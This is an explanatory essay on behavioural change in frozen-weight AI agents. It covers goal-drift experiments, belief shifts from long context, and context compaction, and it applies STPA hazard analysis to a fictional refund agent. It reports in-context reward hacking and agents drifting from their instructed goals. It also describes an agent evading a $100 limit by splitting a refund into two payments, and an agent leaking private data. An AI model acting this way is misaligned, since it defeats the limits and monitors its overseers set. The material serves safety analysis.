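In the "hybrid" mode, the policy proposes a sequence of movements, and the Doctor either lets up to 16 steps of it run or substitutes a correction of up to five steps. For example, when a bottle's mouth was to one side of a cup, the Doctor moved the bottle sideways without changing the grip, and the policy then poured. The record of a correction contains the reason for it, the method, the result and the conditions for using it again. In this example, the lesson would be to check the alignment before tilting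 further, but the Doctor would still have to measure the distance each time.

After three warm-up attempts at a task, a fixed rule chooses the mode for the rest of the run. If the average score is below 30%, the Doctor takes over all the movements, and otherwise the hybrid mode continues. In Eslami and Yu's levels, switching to the Doctor changes the strategy as well as the memory, but it can happen only once, so rapid switching can't make the system unstable.

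Yu and colleagues tested the system on 54 simulated tasks. The average score rose from 49.74 in the warm-up attempts to 57.10 in later ones. Performance improved on 24 tasks, declined on 20 and stayed the same on 10. The score for aligning blocks rose from 0 to 100, while the score for playing a xylophone fell from 100 to 50. More than half of the overall gain came from the eight tasks that tested open-ended instructions.

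These numbers are weak evidence that the records helped. Yu and colleagues assembled the results from several runs after the fact and kept the highest valid score where they had a choice. The warm-up attempts already used the Doctor and its records, so they don't show how the system performs without memory. Later attempts also differed in other ways, including who controlled the arms. The researchers acknowledge these problems and call for a controlled comparison of persistent and reset records.

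That comparison would have to specify which memory to clear. The policy has a short history of camera images, the Doctor has its context, the records carry lessons between attempts, and past scores affect the choice of mode. Clearing the Doctor's context would leave the records, so the next attempt would start with the old lessons. Some of those lessons could be wrong, because the software checks that a record has the required fields but not that its diagnosis is true. The records are at least written in words, so an engineer can read them and look for the mistake. That is much harder to do with the 16 numbers inside the quadrotor controller.

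## How language model agents change during a run and between runs

Akkaya and colleagues timed a robot hand's flips before and after they erased its memory. Language model agents rarely repeat one action fifty times under the same conditions, so researchers have instead built simulations in which each action shows which of two goals the agent is following.

Pan and colleagues described an early version of the problem in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one example, an agent tries to increase engagement on Twitter by reading its earlier posts and writing more controversial ones. Engagement rises, but the posts also become more toxic. A test on a fixed set of prompts can miss this, because the change depends on how the audience responds to the agent's earlier posts.

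### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Later experiments measure goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No stock was both profitable and low-emission, so every purchase showed which goal the agent was following. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent received news and emails that favored the other goal but never told it to switch.

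The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it invests in them under pressure. An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2. After 30 quarters, four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal.

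In a harder test, the agent was instructed to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Every model drifted more after a longer temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 quarters and filled more than 90,000 tokens. Its few lapses were failures to sell stocks left over from that phase. The other models also failed to sell leftover stocks more often than they bought the wrong ones.

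This resembles a second sense of "goal drift", which *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a temporary subgoal taking over from the overall goal. In a team of agents, for example, an agent assigned to check answers may reject correct ones because it accepts only answers that are beyond doubt.

Arike and colleagues' score can't show whether an agent drifts gradually or suddenly, because it is calculated from all purchases so far. Suppose an agent buys only the right stocks for ten quarters and only the wrong ones for the next twenty, with the same budget each quarter. Its behavior changes only once, but its score rises gradually from 0 after quarter 10 to 0.33 after quarter 15, 0.5 after quarter 20 and 0.67 after quarter 30.

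To look for the cause of the drift, the researchers also replaced the temporary phase with a single message of equal length that repeated one token. Drift mostly stayed low, so the amount of text between the instructions and the current step can't explain much of it. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behavior. Arike and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive", because most correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't buy anything, so a high score in this test could mean that it stopped functioning rather than that it took on another goal.

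### Drift that passes from one model to another

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored the portfolio at each step, so an agent that corrected itself could return to a drift score of zero. Over 30 steps under pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift. Only GPT-4o mini, an older model included for comparison, drifted.

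They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had each newer model continue from GPT-4o mini's context for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stayed on course on their own, generally moved further toward the wrong stocks. Models that reason at length before acting resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

This is good evidence that the context can carry drift. The newer models' weights played no part in the first 30 steps, and these models didn't drift when they started with a fresh context. But they also inherited stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought, which account for part of each score. In the longest test with a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero within ten steps.

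The effect also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation, in which the agent orders a hospital emergency queue and must put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths push it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under that pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable remaining drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio. (This test is also a reminder that drift is a departure from instructions, which could be bad ones.)

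### Beliefs and actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a long activity. In one activity, two models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for up to ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by political figures and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The researchers also gave models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position, and had another model identify that position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

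| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: actions | Reading: stated | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

Some of these changes are probably random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But in the reading test, stated positions moved toward the politics of the text the model had read, which chance wouldn't produce.

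In the same study, when one model tried to persuade another, the target's stated positions changed early and then settled, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer conservative texts produced larger shifts, and progressive texts tended to have their effect early or not at all.

What a model says may also not match what it does. After a debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its actions more often than its stated positions, while GPT-5 did the opposite. In Arike and colleagues' hardest setting, the goals that models stated at the end of a run matched their drift scores, but Menon and colleagues saw models that seemed to know the right goal and still failed to pursue it. A shop's refund agent could therefore state its current limit correctly when asked, even if it was already paying out more.

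### Whether drift levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift usually settles at a limited level. In one of their tests, a model had to keep rewriting a text in three bullet points and a formal tone while the user pushed increasingly hard for something conversational. In another, models played customers of an online shop or an airline and had to stick to a goal. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal and the full conversation. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

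For three open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 7B), the divergence fluctuated around a level instead of growing. Restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered it for most models, though it sometimes rose again afterward. For the smaller Llama model, the estimated long-run level fell from 20.4 to 17.6.

The evidence that the reminders had an effect is fairly convincing because they were an intervention. The claim that drift levels off is weaker. The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, and a steady difference from GPT-4.1 may just show that the models were different from the start. Dongre and colleagues also plotted the change in divergence at each turn against its current value. Divergence tended to fall after high values, which they interpret as a force that pulls the model back. Random variation around a constant level produces the same pattern, so the plot can't show whether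 a model drifted and recovered or never drifted. For example, if the divergence were 14, 18, 15 and 17, the changes would be +4, −3 and +2, with the only fall after the highest value.

### What a fresh context undoes

If the weights are frozen and the harness starts from the same instructions with no stored notes, a fresh context restores the agent's original behavior, apart from randomness, because *f* receives the same input as before. A fresh context would also undo the belief changes that Geng and colleagues measured, though they didn't test how long those changes last if the conversation moves on to other things.

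A fresh context doesn't undo an agent's effects on the outside world. A new trading agent would inherit the old agent's stocks. If the refund agent has paid a $140 claim, the money is gone, and other customers may have heard about it.

Changing the instructions while keeping the context is less reliable than starting over. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then edited the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude's reasoning version mostly switched. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely, which looks more like recognizing a task than like gradual adjustment. But the simulation offered only two goals, so the agents had little opportunity to settle in between.

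Agents can also act on an outdated fact even though the current one is in their context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls this state drift. Better search through stored notes can't fix it, because the agent already has the current fact. If the supervisor wrote at noon that there would be no more exceptions, and the refund agent still paid $140 at two o'clock, that could be state drift.

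Such cases are hard to identify. On one benchmark, two passes by the same AI judge agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge from a different model family agreed much less, at 0.37, and human reviewers found less state drift than the AI judge did.

### Compaction

In a long run, the harness eventually compacts the context, replacing older text with a summary. If *K* is the procedure that produces the summary, the agent's next action is then *f*(*K*(*c*), *x*) instead of *f*(*c*, *x*), even if nothing has happened in the shop. The summary is good enough if the two actions are the same for every request *x* that might arrive, a stricter requirement than accuracy.

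A summary that omits details can change the toy refund agent's limit, which rises from $100 to $150 after three approved exceptions. If the summary lists the approvals of $120, $135 and $150, the limit stays at $150. If it records only that the supervisor approved "some exceptions", the agent can no longer count them, and the limit drops back to $100. A summary could also turn the three decisions into a general statement, such as "the supervisor accepts refunds up to $150". This would make no difference to the toy agent, which only counts approvals, but a real model might treat it as permission, even though the supervisor approved three particular requests and never set such a rule.

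Leaving a subject out of the summary may not remove its influence either. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in their political texts that were most relevant to the survey questions and found no consistent reduction in belief change. When they masked the 200 most relevant sentences in each of three conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90% of cases, while DeepSeek V3.1 did so in less than 7%. They think a text's overall framing has more influence than its specific statements, but the similarity measure they used to choose the sentences may have missed some relevant ones.

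Compaction happens at a known moment, which makes its effects easier to test. The harness could run the same sample of refund requests just before and just after it compacts the context, without carrying out the resulting actions, and compare the decisions. This works even when part of the summary is encrypted, as in Codex, because nobody has to read the summary.

### An explicit state with a fixed update rule

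A designer can also take part of the agent's state out of the text and store it as numbers that change by a known rule. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) does this for emotional tone. The software keeps three numbers outside a 7-billion-parameter language model and describes them in the model's prompt at every turn. The analysis focuses on one of them, *v*, which is positive for a friendly tone and negative for a hostile one.

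After each turn, a word-counting program estimated the tone of the latest exchange, *v̂*. The software then updated *v* by the rule

*uₜ₊₁* = *μuₜ* + (1 − *μ*)(*v̂ₜ* − *vₜ*) and *vₜ₊₁* = *vₜ* + *uₜ₊₁*

where *u* is the speed at which the tone is changing and *μ* is its inertia. Suppose *v* and *u* start at zero, and the conversation turns hostile and stays at −0.5. With *μ* = 0, *v* reaches −0.5 after one turn. With *μ* = 0.8, it moves through −0.10, −0.26 and −0.44 to −0.59, so it overshoots. With *μ* = 0.95, it has only reached −0.22 after four turns.

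Subaharan ran a scripted 25-turn conversation five times with each of four versions. The conversation became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. With *μ* = 0 and *μ* = 0.8, the tone became positive again at turn 14 in all ten runs. With *μ* = 0.95, it never recovered before the conversation ended. In the version with no stored state, the tone stayed near zero throughout, so there was little to recover from, though Subaharan also counts this version as failing to recover.

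The experiment shows that a designer can control how quickly part of an agent's state changes, and that too much inertia leaves the agent stuck in an old state. It mainly measures a number that the software updates, so it gives less evidence about the model's replies. A check with fixed settings found differences in tone, but the model can still ignore a number in its prompt. Subaharan suggests that the same method could regulate other lasting traits, such as cooperativeness.

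### Notes that last from one season to the next

*Mímir* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that decides how much to irrigate a field each day and writes notes for itself between growing seasons. The daily decisions and the notes work on two time scales, like the inner and outer loops of an adaptive controller.

In the daily loop, a language model proposes an amount of water, and a simulator calculates its effect on the soil. The model can revise its proposal for up to three rounds. Ordinary software then tries several amounts around the resulting proposal, along with no water and a full refill, and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations, using the lowest cost to break ties. A final check limits the amount to what the soil can hold.

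In one example, the soil held 19.7 mm of water and could hold 71.8 mm, and the forecast was dry, so the system could apply at most 52.1 mm. The model proposed 8 mm, reduced it to 4 mm after the first simulation, and finally chose 0 mm.

The seasonal loop looks for recurring patterns, such as the simulator repeatedly correcting the same kind of mistake. If a pattern recurs often enough, the system writes a principle that records when it applies, what to do, any exceptions and the supporting evidence. Later prompts include the active principles. If no pattern qualifies, the notes stay the same. The loop can't change the model's weights, the simulator, the scoring rule or the limits on irrigation.

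Liu and colleagues tested the system on historical weather and soil data. They measured its performance with a cost that combines water use, crop stress, runoff and water lost below the roots. Without its notes, the agent's cost rose from 103.0 to 157.5, and its water use rose from 3.40 to 4.41 mm. In a separate test over nine consecutive seasons, the cost didn't improve steadily. It varied a lot, peaked at 272.15 in the fifth year and was lower afterward. That test doesn't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the weather, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that every note helps.

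Starting a new conversation doesn't undo what Mímir has learned, because the harness loads the notes again. To undo it, an operator would have to switch off a principle or restore an earlier version, and each principle records its version and whether it is active. A bad note can still cause harm within the fixed limits. In the example, no note can make the system apply more than 52.1 mm that day, but there is no minimum, so the final check wouldn't stop a note from leading the agent to water too little. The simulator might, since the software always compares the model's suggestion with a full refill, but the simulator's daily predictions cover only the next 24 hours.

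*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines how an agent's changes to its own model, memory, tools or workflow can go wrong. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memory, and others introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools. These problems also affected agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent's memory, tools and workflow can all change while its weights stay frozen.

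### A frozen agent inside a learned harness

The harness can learn too. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (Paul, July 2026) tests a controller that chooses how to set up a frozen language model for each task. It controls six settings: prompt style, tool use, use of past examples, amount of planning, amount of checking and maximum number of steps. Each has three options, which gives 3⁶ = 729 configurations.

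One learning controller was a bandit, which estimates how well each configuration works, usually picks the best and sometimes tries another at random. The other used REINFORCE, an algorithm that raises the probability of choices that led to high rewards. The reward counted success and compliance with rules, and subtracted penalties for cost, delay and unsupported claims. Paul compared both controllers with random choice and with a static prompt whose examples an optimizer had selected beforehand by testing them on a small set of tasks.

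The study used 120 tasks, divided equally among customer-database work, programming, and questions that require several documents. It logged 4,620 attempts in all. The table shows the success rates in the main experiment.

| Task | Model | Random | Static prompt | Bandit | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database work | Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 56 | 64 | 68 |
| Database work | Claude Haiku | 64 | 96 | 60 | 62 |
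| Programming | Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 88 | 72 | 76 |
| Programming | Claude Haiku | 94 | 88 | 93 | 95 |
| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 12 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | Claude Haiku | 22 | 39 | 24 | 23 |

Both learning controllers beat the static prompt in two of the table's six rows, which doesn't quite support Paul's summary that the static prompt matched or beat them for every task and model. But neither result is strong evidence for learning. In the first row, each figure comes from 25 attempts, so 68% and 56% are 17 and 14 successes. In the fourth, random choice did about as well as the controllers. On a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, the static prompt came first in all three kinds of task.

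The learning controllers had too little experience to choose well among 729 configurations. Paul gave them 300 attempts at database work with Claude Haiku, too few for a controller to try each configuration even once. Their success rates stayed between 61% and 65%, compared with 96% for the static prompt. The static prompt may also have had better examples, since an optimizer had chosen them for this purpose. That prompt was also a product of learning from experience, but the learning stopped before deployment, as in Åström's description of auto-tuning.

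*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (Paul, 2026), a companion paper, describes the system as two policies. The frozen model chooses actions, and an outer policy with its own adjustable parameters, *φ*, chooses the configuration. Paul calls a controller stable if its average reward doesn't fall by more than a set margin as it gains experience. The reward trended slightly downward in three of four runs of 60 attempts each, which Paul attributes to the runs being short.

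The companion paper also tested the controller's confidence as a signal for when to ask a person for help. The controller succeeded about 60% of the time, but its average confidence in its chosen configuration was 0.0014, about 1 in 729. A rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would send every case.

This system is an adaptive controller in the ordinary sense, even though the language model's weights are frozen. Clearing the context doesn't reset *φ*, so a tester who wants the original behavior back has to restore *φ* separately.

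### Watching sequences of actions

Actions that look harmless one at a time can be a problem together. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had begun to monitor sequences of actions, following incidents with models that work on long tasks. The refund agent could get around its $100 rule by paying a $140 claim as two $70 refunds. A monitor that checked each payment separately would approve both, but one that checked the whole sequence could detect that they were for the same claim.

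A record of actions shows when an agent's behavior changed and what came before, but it rarely shows why. For example, a log of three approved exceptions followed by a $140 refund fits three explanations. The agent may have inferred that the supervisor is lenient, it may have copied the word "approved" from the previous three cases, or it may have misread the fourth request and would have paid the refund even if that request had come first.

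Experiments that alter or transfer a model's context can identify which stored information a change in the agent depends on, though not how the model uses it. Menon and colleagues moved a context from one model to another and found that drift could transfer with it. Arike and colleagues replaced parts of the context and found which replacements made a difference. Like resetting the robot hand's memory, these experiments can't distinguish the fixed-law model from the shifting-law model.

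Frozen weights make these tests easier. If the shop logs the full context at each step, an engineer can later give the same model the same text without one of the three approvals and see whether the agent escalates the $140 request. Repeating this many times would average out the randomness in the model's output. If the weights had changed since that morning, the engineer would first need a copy of the old ones. The method doesn't work if the harness has compacted the context into encrypted form, because the engineer can replay that context but can't remove a single approval from it.

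## How published hazard analyses model AI controllers

A hazard analyst has to identify possible causes of a bad refund before one happens, and so has to decide early on whether the controller could change while it runs. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which sets out the theory behind STPA, Nancy Leveson describes automated controllers as having largely static control algorithms and human controllers as changing theirs. For example, the software on a pressure valve opens the valve at the same pressure until someone reprograms it, whereas a clerk who watches a supervisor approve three exceptions might start granting them herself.

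An agent with frozen weights partly fits both descriptions. Like the valve software, it gets new weights or instructions only when someone installs them. It can change during a morning of refunds much as the clerk does, but unlike the clerk, it returns to where it started when the harness gives it a fresh context. An analyst who treats the agent as ordinary automation would check its algorithm before launch and after each update. Treating it like a human controller adds questions about what it learns while working, so this is the safer choice for any agent that keeps its context from one request to the next.

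Barrett and colleagues chose STPA for AI partly because it has been used to analyse human controllers. They point out that people and AI models are both hard to see inside and can both deceive, though they may differ greatly in speed and in how far their deception can scale.

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) makes a similar distinction between people and machines. It looks for accidents in which ordinary variations in several activities combine, without any single failure, and it assumes that technology varies little. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* drops this assumption for a coding agent, because the agent's output varied as much as a person's and did so at machine speed.

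### Where STPA already allows for change

The STPA handbook's entry for control algorithms that become inadequate over time is the obvious place to record a change in an agent. Barrett and colleagues repeat this entry and add the example of a change "in the controlled process", where the rule stays the same but the conditions it applies to change. For instance, if the shop's prices doubled, a $100 limit would send far more refunds to the supervisor than intended. The entry is broad enough to include a rule that changes, but an analyst thinking only of this example could fail to apply it to the refund agent.

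John Thomas of MIT, who wrote the handbook with Leveson, lists "process changes" and "incorrect modification or adaptation" as separate causes of bad decisions in his tutorial slides, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024). A controller can adapt without anyone editing it, so an analyst who attributes the $140 refund to a change in the agent's control algorithm can classify it under the second cause.

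Thomas also sorts loss scenarios by where the trouble starts. Take the Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe control action was cutting the engines in the air. He would have an analyst consider four possibilities:

- The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, and the computer cuts the engines anyway.
- The sensors wrongly show a landing, as in the real accident.
- The computer gives no command to cut the engines, but they receive one from somewhere else.
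- The engines stop without receiving any command.

The $140 refund is an example of the first possibility if the agent received the correct amount and still had the $100 rule in its context. For such cases, Thomas suggests examining the controller's responsibilities, control algorithm, process model, interpretation of inputs, internal state, and any other inputs that could conflict with the correct ones. An analyst who treats the agent's algorithm as fixed would still find the three approvals under internal state or other inputs. The choice between the fixed-law and shifting-law models is therefore less risky, as long as the analyst works through the whole list.

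The list goes into more detail about beliefs. A controller can fail to update a belief, update it wrongly, update it too early or too late, stop updating it too soon, or keep updating it for too long. A refund agent with state drift, which keeps paying refunds after the supervisor has ruled out further exceptions, may have failed to update a belief.

Responsibilities can change too. Thomas says that they can be fixed in the design, given to the controller in real time, or developed and changed by the controller itself. A refund agent would be changing its own responsibilities if it came to see its job as keeping customers happy.

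According to Thomas, analysts tested this approach for eight years on projects in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and software, and it always found causes that earlier analyses had missed. He is describing his own method, and a longer checklist can be expected to find more. He also acknowledges that it has more rules and takes longer to learn. The tests compared ways of searching for causes, so they don't show whether an agent is better described as having a fixed or a changing control algorithm.

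### People as the controllers

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 illustrate where analysts place an AI model in the control structure. In each, researchers demonstrate an analysis they proposed themselves, and none of the papers compares the fixed-law and shifting-law models on the same agent. The teams also overlap. Sean Fillingham worked on two of the papers, and Yining Hong and Christian Kästner worked on the other two.

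Barrett and colleagues built a table of possible causes of losing control of an AI system. Analysts can use the table as prompts in the fourth step of STPA. It covers one simple arrangement, in which people are the controllers and the AI is part of the process they control, so it does not cover AI controllers.

In this arrangement, a change in the AI causes trouble mainly by making a person's beliefs out of date. In the shop example, the controller would be whoever is responsible for the refund agent, and the false belief would be that the agent still escalates everything above $100. That belief is false whether the agent's control algorithm has changed or only its state, so the analyst can find the problem without choosing between the two models. But the analysis explains less about why the agent issued the refund.

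Barrett and colleagues define a process model for an AI controller, although they don't analyze AI controllers. A human controller's understanding of the process comes from "education and experience", while an AI controller's comes from pre-training, post-training or further fine-tuning. The definition for AI includes a counterpart to education but not to experience on the job. Under a strict reading, the refund agent's process model would stay the same all morning and would not include its new belief about the supervisor. The paper's glossary defines a process model more broadly, as the internal beliefs that a controller uses to make decisions.

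The table also appears not to cover a frozen model whose behavior shifts as its context grows. Its row on an AI that changes gives online learning and model updates as examples, and both normally involve new weights. Barrett and colleagues call the table preliminary and incomplete, so an analyst could add a row for this case.

In their worked example, which goes further than the table, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to flag conversations that may involve bomb threats, and human controllers check samples of what it flags and what it ignores. In one scenario, the agent learns while in use that certain patterns predict threats better than the search terms its controllers chose, and starts to rely on those patterns. The controllers notice that it is ignoring some of their terms and force it to use them again, which makes a missed threat more likely. Barrett and colleagues don't specify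 how the agent learns, so it could be learning in context.

In another scenario, someone adds a keyword to the agent's instructions, and the agent recalibrates its whole approach. Barrett and colleagues give this as an example of updating the AI's "parameters", although adding text to a prompt doesn't change the weights. A supporter of the shifting-law model would also describe it as a parameter update.

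They also recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes. A change procedure starts when someone proposes a change, so it would not cover the change that three approvals made to the shop's agent, which nobody proposed. An audit is more likely to catch the problem if it samples decisions from late in a long context as well as from the start.

People are also the source of change in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, where Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analyse a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They treat its language model as an "unreliable" component and look for controllers to put around it, such as monitoring and alerts. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they identified 145 possible losses for 20 groups of stakeholders and then 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50.

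Hong and colleagues then examined one control action in detail: data scientists changing the model's version or its prompts. They could upgrade the model before they understand the effects, or respond too late because they have too much data to review. In both cases the assistant's behavior changes because a person decided to change it.

One of the 50 hazards is that the assistant fails to adapt to its users' preferences. A proposed remedy is to collect users' feedback on its recommendations and use it to improve later ones. This would make the assistant adaptive, but it would also create new risks. For example, users who enjoy dangerous trails could teach it to recommend them. The detailed example covers the data scientists' decisions, so it doesn't test whether the method would catch such a problem. Still, an analyst can't treat every change in an agent's behavior as a hazard, since a lack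 of change can be one too.

### An agent as a controller

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* models an AI agent as a controller. The system is a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, where a coding agent works on the company's own software. A safety team oversees a software engineer and the agent, the engineer directs the agent, and the agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands. So the agent is both a controller and a process that other controllers act on.

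The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and used a second copy of the model to group them into 35 general types. Each type has a list of the unsafe control actions it could explain, which shows the controllers it applies to. The table compares four types that involve a controller's experience or training.

| Type of loss scenario | What goes wrong | Controllers it applies to |
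|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Good past results lead the controller to stop checking | Engineer, safety team, agent |
| Over-correction | After one incident, the controller's threshold for acting swings too far the other way | Engineer, safety team |
| Normalization of deviance | Repeated false alarms gradually shift the threshold until the controller ignores real threats | Engineer, safety team |
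| Eagerness to finish | The controller's learned policy favors finishing the task over waiting or stopping | Engineer, agent |

The refund agent stops escalating unusual requests after several turn out fine, which closely matches normalization of deviance. But the analysis applies this type only to people. It describes the coding agent as having a fixed bias from training, and of the three experience-based types, it extends only over-trust to that agent. This resembles Leveson's distinction between static automation and changing people, even though the agent here is a controller.

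That pattern may be an accident of the grouping, since a language model did the grouping and the researchers describe the results as candidates, not a complete list. They also say that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They had no operational data to confirm that the hazards occur in practice. An analyst could fix the omission by checking whether each loss scenario written for a person could also happen to the agent.

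The same paper mentions context mainly as a limit on the agent. Its description of the company lists the context window and compaction alongside sandboxing, which restricts what software can reach, and other constraints on how agents pass information to each other. That grouping is reasonable, but a long context also gives a single agent more to learn from.

The paper's FRAM analysis includes a way for an agent's earlier work to affect its later work. The agent writes code, people approve it, and the agent later reads that code as context for its next task. Over months, the tests and documentation come to reflect the agent's own judgments, including its mistakes. Starting with a fresh context wouldn't undo this, because those judgments are recorded in the codebase. The analysis also includes a sudden change, which happens when the company installs a new model while its monitoring still suits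 the old one.

### Context as a path for information

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give context a larger role in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, noting that a tool's output can influence all later reasoning once it is in the context. They are mostly concerned with where information goes. In their example, an agent manages a calendar with tools that list events, change events and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues the reason.

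Their version of STPA produces requirements, which developers translate into rules for software outside the agent. This software checks each tool call before it runs. One rule forbids emails containing data that should be kept private from the recipient. Another requires the agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes an event. The software can block, require or allow a call, or ask the user to confirm it.

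The software can enforce the privacy rule only if it can identify which data are private, so Doshi and colleagues propose that tools label their outputs for confidentiality and trustworthiness. They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Its analyzer checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyzer quickly found private data leaking into an email when the rules were absent. After the rules were added, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is a proof about a simplified model of the system. When the paper was written, they still planned to build software to enforce the rules on real agents.

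Labels alone wouldn't prevent the $140 refund. The three approvals came from a legitimate supervisor, so the software would rightly label them trustworthy, and they contained nothing secret. The problem is what the agent inferred from them. A rule about the order of actions would work better. For example, the software could reject any refund above $100 unless the supervisor had already approved that particular request. This check would block the payment whether the agent's control law had changed or only its state.

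But such a rule covers only behavior that someone thought to specify. If the three approvals also led the agent to accept late returns, a rule limiting refund amounts would not block late refunds below the limit.

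## One agent analyzed under both models

The refund shop and all its numbers are fictional, so analyzing its agent can show what each model leads an analyst to conclude but not how often real agents fail. Suppose the shop runs an STPA before launch to find out how the agent could pay out money it shouldn't. The agent has the same three control actions and $100 rule as before. It handles a whole day of requests in one context. At closing time a separate program reads the day's log and writes notes, which the harness loads into the next morning's context.

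### Losses and hazards

The shop starts with what it refuses to lose. One loss is money paid on refunds that it wouldn't have approved (L-1). Another is the trust of customers who were owed a refund and didn't get one (L-2). Two states of the system lead to these losses:

- **H-1:** The shop has refunded more than $100 on a claim that no person has approved. [L-1]
- **H-2:** A customer with a valid claim has waited more than two days for a refund. [L-2]

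Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to write a component or a cause into a hazard. The hazard "The agent's limit has risen" would include both, and it would commit the shop to the shifting-law model in the first step. H-1 mentions only the shop's money and a person's approval, so supporters of either model can accept it. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H-1, the constraint is that the shop must not refund more than $100 on a claim unless a person has approved that claim.

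Both sentences refer to the total paid on a claim, so two $70 payments on one unapproved claim create the hazard even though each is below $100.

### The control structure and the unsafe control actions

In the control structure, the supervisor controls the agent by writing its instructions and by approving or refusing the claims it escalates. The agent controls the payment system. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. The agent is responsible for paying claims above $100 only after approval, so it needs a true belief about whether a person has approved the claim it is handling. This requires feedback that links each approval to a claim.

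Suppose the shop's escalation tool returns only the word "approved" and an amount. Nothing in the context then shows which claim the approval covers, or that it covers only one. The analyst has found this design flaw before considering how the agent learns.

The third step goes through the ways in which issuing a refund could be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
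| The agent takes it | **UCA-1:** The agent issues a refund above $100 on a claim that no person has approved. [H-1] |
| The agent takes it to excess | **UCA-2:** The agent issues several refunds on one unapproved claim, which add up to more than $100. [H-1] |
| The agent doesn't take it | **UCA-3:** The agent doesn't refund a valid claim of $100 or less. [H-2] |
| The agent takes it too late | **UCA-4:** The agent refunds an approved claim more than two days after the customer made it. [H-2] |

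The handbook's remaining category, an action that stops too soon or lasts too long, doesn't apply, because a refund has no duration.

UCA-1, the $140 refund from the earlier example, has to describe the actual situation. Leveson and Thomas treat "when the controller wrongly believes" as a mistake in this step, because a false belief is a possible cause, and causes come later. The two models have agreed so far because the first three steps describe the agent from outside, where its actions are the same under both models.

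An analyst could still write UCA-1 too narrowly. The handbook allows a UCA to mention earlier actions, so "the agent issues a refund above $100 after three approved exceptions" has the correct form. But it leaves out every other way the agent could issue the same refund.

### Loss scenarios in the fixed-law model

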